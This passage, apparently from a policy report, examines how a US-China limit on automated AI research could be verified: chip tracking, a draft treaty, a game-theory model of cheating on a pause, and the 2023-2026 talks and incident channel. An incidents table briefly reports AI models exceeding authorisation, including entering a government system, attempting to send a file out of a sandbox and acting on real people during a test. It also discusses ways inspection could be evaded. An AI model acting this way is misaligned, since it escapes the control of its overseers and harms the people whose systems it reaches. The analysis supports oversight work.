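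Small experiments could go undetected within the measurement error. If the readings failed to account for 2% of the computing work at a site with 10,000 H100s, that share would equal the work of 200 chips, 25 times the eight that are enough for many discoveries. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for work that uses thousands of chips for months, so missing small experiments is a limit of its scope more than a flaw.

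The three technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until researchers solve many problems, such as confirming that a finished chip matches its published design. IFP optimistically estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification.

A blunter option is to restrict the network. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so slow connections between servers would make large training runs impractical while still letting small groups of chips serve users. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found some form of network restriction in five of the eight proposals it compared. Such a restriction would not affect experiments that fit in one server.

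The layers of verification that rely on people could start much sooner. Scher's model for whistleblowing is an American financial programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Reporting a secret state project is far more dangerous than reporting a bank, so Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. No country has used that right, which suggests that governments may hesitate to demand inspections even when a treaty allows them.

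### Finding the chips

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. They would also have to find undeclared sites, because they can only monitor chips they know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, which draw ten megawatts and need cooling towers that look odd on a small building. That figure rests on one analysis, in which a program found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A government that tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might succeed, though hiding one near the top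 of that range would be difficult.

Sales records narrow the search. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for. These figures come from public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to trace more.

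### Moving research into its own buildings

Physically separating AI research from ordinary work could make the two easier to tell apart. The AI Futures Project proposes this in Plan A, its imagined agreement between the United States and China. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, most data centres would be allowed only to run approved models for users. Training, experiments and the agents that do AI research would be confined to special research centres, and American and Chinese auditors would check the logs.

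Nearly all the code and results from these centres would become public. To stop anyone from smuggling out a model, the plan would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about five weeks to copy, assuming one byte per parameter.

Publishing research would also help secret projects. The plan's very rough estimate is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14% if researchers and auditors could not leave the site or send anything out. The plan accepts these leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger danger than covert projects. That judgement is shaky, since *Additional Research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects. The politics look even harder, because the US government would have to accept that China could shut down chips in American data centres. As Astral Codex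 Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains, the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government halt them.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

Researchers at MIRI have written a stricter agreement in full. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main rules are:

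- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as many.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
- Research that advances general AI or makes cheating easier is illegal, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

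The numbers are reasonably consistent. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach the lower threshold in about 18 days but would take five years to reach the upper one.

Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban threshold at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the MIRI figure. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

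The research ban is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too, but argue that a limit on compute alone would soon fail. The training compute needed for a given capability has fallen by about two thirds each year, and a single invention can cut it by more. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut it to about a seventh.

Critics also worry that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and control data centres. Supporters of a limit reply that racing carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is near, since otherwise the world would have built the surveillance for nothing.

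The strongest objection to the draft today is that it may be out of date. The draft aims to stop development before AI can automate AI research, and it acknowledges that controlling such systems once they exist would require more invasive measures than limits on training. A ban on new training runs would leave OpenAI's current research agents running, so inspectors would have to monitor what existing models do.

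Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages that begin with transparency.

### Li Gan's model of a pause

Even a pause that both countries kept could become less stable over time. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how much time each would have to respond if the other secretly restarted its research.

In this model, capability F runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability F_B grows at the rate

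dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The follower's progress has two parts. The first is its own research, which starts at speed a, grows with compute at rate γ, and gets a boost φ as the follower's models improve. The second is diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. The follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, which supplies 81% of its early progress.

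If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap shrinks. With own research at a constant speed a and an initial gap G, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. When diffusion brings four times as much progress as own research, a six-month lead takes about twelve months to close.

If both countries stop automated AI research, the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding chips, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it will need to catch up.

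To test whether a country would gain by cheating, Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. These payoffs are calculated from assumed values. For example, Gan values survival at 1 and half of the control over AI's future at 2, assumes a 10% risk of catastrophe under a mutual pause, and subtracts 0.2 for pausing. The payoff from a mutual pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

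Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. If they do so before the follower catches up, the leader restarts and the cheat gets only the racing payoff of 1. With w months to find it, the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−m × w), and cheating stops being worthwhile once m reaches

ln((3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)) / w = 0.383 / w

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 × m to monitoring. Neither will accept a loss larger than its gain, so m can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The agreement therefore needs a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

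| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window shrinks to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement is no longer worth the monitoring it requires. Even before then, both sides could still race, so the model shows when cooperation could last but doesn't establish that it would.

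The two countries could gain time by also committing to the same safety research and verifying it. Gan estimates that this would make a three-year pause about a third less risky. If the assumed 10% risk falls by that much, cooperation stays worthwhile until month 25.5. Also halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. By then, a country that cheated could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended, so the model no longer applies.

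### How much the dates depend on the inputs

| Change to the example | Last month at which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Full-speed progress from F = 0 to F = 1 takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |
| The leader's time to respond also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
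| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and calls the dates conditional boundaries, not predictions. With the much higher risks from the scenario used in the rest of the model, cooperation would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating.

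The follower in the main example also looks weaker than China. Its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, whereas leading Chinese labs have perhaps a tenth as much compute as their American rivals. Gan's results for more closely matched countries suggest that a ratio of a tenth would bring the date forward to between month 2.5 and month 8.

Deterrence in the model is also weak. With the minimum monitoring, cheating would still succeed 68% of the time, and a country holds back only because the consequences of getting caught would be so severe. A government willing to accept at most a 10% chance of a successful breakout would need a monitoring rate of about 0.19 from the first day, more than three times what either country would agree to.

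Other assumptions in the model may be too pessimistic. It treats being overtaken as decisive, yet in Gan's own simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches F = 1 first. The model also assumes that compute keeps growing, which is the only reason time runs out. The MIRI draft would cap chip production, so time would run out more slowly. Without such a cap, a pause gives less and less warning the longer it lasts, whatever numbers one chooses.

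### What could be checked now

Inspectors could already count chips at declared sites, interview staff, use satellites to look for large data centres and confirm that a data centre was switched off. These methods could help verify a halt to large training runs at known sites, but not a rule that allowed some AI research and banned the rest. IFP warns that, without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for a pause.

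The tools for checking a more selective limit will probably take years to develop. Chips need new designs to produce trustworthy records, and manufacturers then have to adopt those designs. Engineers also still have to build network taps and sensors and have skilled attackers try to fool them. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which may be before these tools are ready.

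Open weights make any limit on compute easier to evade, because a secret project can download a capable model instead of training one. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored have about 1.3 terabytes of memory. If both models were compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit, at 1.5 terabytes, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would, at about 0.3 terabytes. A ban on future releases would not remove copies that have already been downloaded.

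Algorithmic progress shrinks the sites that inspectors have to find. If the compute needed keeps falling by two thirds a year, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s today will take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Satellites can spot a site that holds 10,000 H100s, but one with 120 could nearly fit in a shipping container. At the faster pace that Chan and colleagues report, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, the fall to 120 would take less than two and a half years.

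A research ban would slow this decline if people obeyed it. Otherwise governments would have to keep lowering the threshold until it covered computers that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

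## The official talks since 2023 and the obstacles they have met

The American and Chinese governments are far from agreeing to limit automated AI research in a way that inspectors could check. In three years of occasional talks, they have agreed to discuss AI, to keep people in control of nuclear weapons and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The public accounts of those agreements do not mention automated research.

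### From California to Shenzhen

| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, near San Francisco | Agreed to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | First talks, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | People should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| 13 to 15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreed to start a new dialogue |
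| 24 to 26 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | By the American account, people must be involved in major military decisions |

The Geneva meeting was mostly preparation for later talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese objected to American chip controls. Both sides called the discussion constructive but announced no joint projects or rules.

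The Lima statement was more specific. Before the September 2026 summit, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It probably required little of either government, since neither was publicly planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. It also included no way to verify compliance.

After Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration showed little interest in AI safety talks and concentrated on chips. That changed with his visit to Beijing in May 2026. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Trump sounded less sure, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,'" while the countries were competing.

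Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He also described China as substantially behind, so at least one senior American official saw a large US lead as compatible with talks.

### The September agreement

In July, Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property to be the main topics on the agenda in Washington. It also reported that Chinese state media thought the Americans wanted talks because they feared losing the race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month. Commentators in each country could therefore tell their audiences that the other side was negotiating from weakness.

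Bessent was due to lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI, according to Chen (2026) in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. But when he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, the agenda also included trade and critical minerals (*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also describes the AI discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

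The White House announced the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and would set up a channel for "SI incidents". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Beijing did not comment immediately, but both governments confirmed the channel the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

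Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, soon wrote that the new dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. China wants almost the opposite. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the arrangement mostly reflected American thinking, because it covered only safety and warnings between two countries. According to The Paper's *中美人工智能对话机制更多体现美方思路？* (2026), Guo did not directly dispute this and said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue and other channels. Xinhua's Japanese service reports that he also stressed the central role of the United Nations.

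### What happened in November

Bessent set out his plans for the Shenzhen meeting in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also expected them to set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither the Chinese report of the summit nor Bessent's comments afterwards mention a separate session. The governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. If so, it was short, since the whole meeting lasted an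 hour and also covered trade and Iran, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

Bessent did announce one result on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the pledge. On AI, it reports only that Xi called for closer coordination against safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control.

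Governments often leave things out of their summaries, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong. But without a joint text, neither side can hold the other to specific wording. Both governments could also accept the pledge and still disagree about whether a person who approves a hundred AI-suggested targets in an hour is "involved".

### Two accounts of the same dialogue

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
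|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| General purpose | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Channel for incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Exchanging ways to test models before release | Expected, according to Bessent | Not listed |
| Human control | Over consequential decisions, and in major military operations | Over AI in general |
| Wider rules | No global governance | The United Nations should have the central role |

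The overlap between the two governments' stated plans is narrow. Both say they will discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel, and both mention human control. Only the American side has publicly listed pre-release testing, the item closest to joint assessment. Such testing would still miss the models that labs use internally for research, unless the two sides also agreed to test models before internal use.

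An official who doesn't want to report an incident could avoid doing so by interpreting "super intelligence" narrowly. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry and Xinhua still use the old one. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond today's. The July attack on Hugging Face was an "SI incident" by Trump's definition, but by the researchers' definition there may not have been one yet.

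### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a procedure, but a useful warning would probably go through these steps:

1. A company discovers that its model has done something serious, and stops it if possible.
2. The company tells its own government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report abroad.
4. They tell the other government which model was involved, which systems it reached, whether it is still active and how to recognise its traffic.
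5. The other government confirms that it has received the message, checks its own systems and sends back questions or findings.

The July attack shows how the first two steps could delay the rest. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests days after Hugging Face had contained it. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during those days, even over a good channel. A channel between governments therefore needs domestic rules that make companies report incidents quickly.

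The third step needs a definition of a serious incident. Before the September summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan, but some incidents would be hard to classify even under that standard.

| Incident | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics service in June | The model reached a foreign government's system, but OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records |
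| Alibaba's open model tried to send a file to Beijing from a sandbox at Cohere in October | The attempt looked like espionage, but a company outside China was running the model |
| Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations during a British test | The testers had given it internet access, but had not authorised those actions |
| A criminal attacks a power company with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro (hypothetical) | The model is Chinese, but Moonshot cannot see or stop the attack |

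If the Australian system had been Chinese, an American official might have decided that an intrusion with no known access to personal records was too minor to report. If Chinese investigators had then found the traffic first, they would have seen somebody using American servers to explore a government network. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

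For the last row, it is unclear which government should send the warning. Bessent described a system in which each government reports incidents involving its own models, but a warning about an open-weight model would more often have to come from whoever detected the attack. The channel should therefore carry questions and reports from victims as well as admissions from developers.

The governments also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Possible responses range from blocking some internet addresses to demanding that a lab shut down a model, and a government that expected such a demand would be slower to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

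### When a missing warning makes things worse

A channel helps only if the message changes what the other side believes. Suppose Chinese officials detect an intrusion by an American model and think there is a 30% chance that Washington ordered it. They also assume that after a real attack Washington would falsely claim an accident 20% of the time. (These figures are made up for illustration.)

| How often Washington reports a real accident in time | Suspicion after a message | Suspicion after silence |
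|---|---|---|
| Always | 8% | 100% |
| Half the time | 15% | 41% |
| No channel exists | n/a | 30% |

A message about an accident reassures Chinese officials, more so if Washington always reports accidents. But once they expect messages, silence becomes suspicious. If companies tell the US government about only half of their accidents in time, an unreported accident will leave Chinese officials more suspicious than they would have been with no channel. This is a strong reason for Washington to set up domestic reporting before advertising a hotline to China.

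Technical details make a message more believable because the other government can check them against its own records, but they can also expose weaknesses in a lab's security or the abilities of an unreleased model. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. After an intrusion, a government might share the affected addresses and the times of the intrusion, but not the model's abilities or the instructions it received.

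### Lessons from the military hotlines

The United States and China already have crisis lines between their armed forces, and those lines have often failed when needed. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer the phone. The two defence ministries set up a direct telephone link in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

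China has also cut off military contacts in protest, cancelling talks between commanders in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts at the same 2023 summit that led to the Geneva talks on AI.

Two common explanations for the unanswered calls are that Chinese officials cannot say anything useful until their leaders have settled on a position, and that Beijing sees refusing a call as a way to show displeasure. The first problem is easier to solve, because a written alert needs only a duty officer who is allowed to confirm receipt and pass it on. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 used written messages rather than phone calls. Regular test messages would show whether anyone was there to receive an alert.

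The second problem may be smaller for AI accidents than for military ones. In 2023 the Americans were calling about their own deliberate action against a Chinese object. A warning about a runaway agent would help the recipient protect its own networks, so ignoring it would be self-defeating. Beijing could still close the channel after a quarrel over Taiwan or chips. In September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported, but that work would not prevent such a closure unless they agreed to keep the AI line open during disputes.

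### Who negotiates

In Geneva, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. China's technology ministries and internet regulator attended in supporting roles, so American questions about model testing would have gone first to diplomats who did not test models. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of security risks.

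Asia Society blames mismatched staffing for the channel's collapse when Biden left office. The mismatch didn't block talks in 2024, but it helped delay any follow-up until 2026. Bessent and He are better matched in rank, and both have easy access to their leaders. But neither of their offices evaluates AI models, and both also handle trade disputes that could crowd AI off the agenda.

American analysts have proposed a working group and expert exchanges, in which specialists would work under the political leaders. CAISI is the obvious American participant, but the choice of a Chinese counterpart is less clear because the internet regulator writes the safety framework while several institutes and associations do the testing.

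### Chip controls, distillation and the first Chinese condition

In late August the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for successful talks. The first was that the two sides separate real security threats from technological competition. This is difficult because the same model can be a commercial product, a research assistant and a hacking tool.

In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent said that the pledge on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. But he also said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese listener could reasonably conclude that Washington regards holding China back as a security measure.

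Export controls have caused the most persistent quarrel. China protested against them in Geneva. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the day a new American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect. So far, the controls have not blocked the talks but have narrowed them, since each side presumably has less to offer if China's main grievance is not open to negotiation.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this by keeping chip controls out of the talks. Chris McGuire wants the US to tighten those controls at the same time, but the separation seems more likely to last without that. Trading chips for safety commitments would be less useful than it sounds. Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was building up its own suppliers. The US would probably have to offer a more advanced chip, which Trump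 has refused to do.

The accusations of distillation have had a similar effect. Kratsios sent his memo about "industrial-scale" copying three weeks before Trump flew to Beijing, but the leaders still agreed to start a dialogue. Intellectual property was supposed to be a major subject in September, but the public descriptions of the dialogue don't mention it. The dispute does narrow what the talks can cover, because officials who think Chinese labs are copying American models will not want to give those labs more access. If Congress passed sanctions over distillation, Beijing might suspend the talks in protest.

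CCTV's first condition suggests getting around this obstacle by treating distillation as a commercial dispute and handling it elsewhere. American officials might accept that for ordinary copying. They would find it harder to accept if a Chinese lab copied a model's hacking abilities and published the weights, since that would be a security threat by almost any definition.

### Open weights and the exclusion from Mythos

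In May, Bessent aimed to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Chinese labs make this hard by publishing the weights of models as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agreement between the two governments to guard their closed models would do little to stop criminals who could use an open one.

This obstacle removes one of the most natural subjects from the talks. Leaving open models out, as MacCarthy and Schonander propose, makes an agreement easier to reach but does not solve the problem. A more promising approach is to discuss what a lab should test before it publishes weights. The two sides could compare how well precautions work, such as Moonshot's with K3.1 Pro, without asking China to give up open release. China's draft rule on sharing frontier models abroad could later make such tests compulsory, if Beijing dropped the automatic approval for open-source technology.

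In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same software as American ones, so others could use the model to find flaws in their systems before they could use it for defence. But Mythos probably helped bring the two governments together. Bessent cited its sudden jump in ability when he announced in May that the two countries would discuss guardrails.

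The exclusion prevents Chinese officials from checking American claims about Mythos, so the two sides can discuss only methods and reported results. No government is likely to hand a rival its best hacking model. As a smaller step, the two governments could use the incident channel to warn each other of serious flaws in software that both countries rely on. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the channel would cover such flaws, and both countries' spies might prefer to keep some of them secret.

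### Secret vetting and the second condition

CCTV's other condition was that any rules must bind American companies first. In June the administration issued an order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a way to protect government systems and keep the American lead. The best evidence that Washington can restrain its own companies is still that it forced Anthropic to withdraw its top models that month. But the testing framework is secret, so a Chinese negotiator can't tell whether the government acted because the models had failed a safety test or for some other reason.

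The secrecy also undermines Bessent's agenda. He wants to exchange the best ways of testing models before release, but his government will not say publicly how it tests them. Washington could solve this fairly easily by publishing its general procedures and thresholds while keeping the test questions secret, or by briefing Chinese officials in private. The secrecy therefore delays the talks more than it blocks them. A law requiring outside audits would satisfy CCTV's condition more clearly than a voluntary scheme, but it would take longer to adopt.

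China has been less strict about these conditions than CCTV's wording suggests. Beijing agreed to the dialogue a month later, with no public sign that Washington had published its framework or stopped mixing security with competition. The conditions look more like opening demands than requirements for meeting, though they may matter more if the two sides try to negotiate a binding agreement.

### Politics in both capitals

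Trump's reluctance to restrict AI is the largest American obstacle to anything beyond warnings and discussion. He told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A binding limit is unlikely while he holds this view, though his opposition to global rules does not rule out a US-China agreement.

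Bessent also needs agreement within his own government. He had spoken of differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. The Treasury leads the talks, but the Commerce Department enforces the chip controls and includes CAISI. If the two departments disagreed, Bessent could promise an exchange of testing methods that Lutnick's staff were slow to deliver.

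The Republicans lost seats in the November midterm elections, which may make Trump more interested in deals that help farmers than in AI. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that both sides might start with agriculture because AI and chip controls are more contentious. Easier deals could build trust, as Chen hopes, or use up the leaders' limited time together. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the improved relationship.

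Beijing also has political reasons for caution. It presents itself as the champion of rules that include every country, and a private arrangement with Washington is in tension with that position. When the United States and nine other countries signed an AI declaration shortly before the Shenzhen summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive" circles, Yicai reported. China could reduce that tension by describing the incident channel as a model that other countries may join later. The United States might accept more participants, but not a United Nations body in charge.

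Politics has delayed the talks more than any technical problem, and a change of president or a serious quarrel could still stop them. The Geneva channel ended when one of its two sponsors left office. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A permanent office on each side, with named staff and a written procedure, would give the new channel a better chance of surviving. The leaders' next opportunity to set up these offices is their meeting in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
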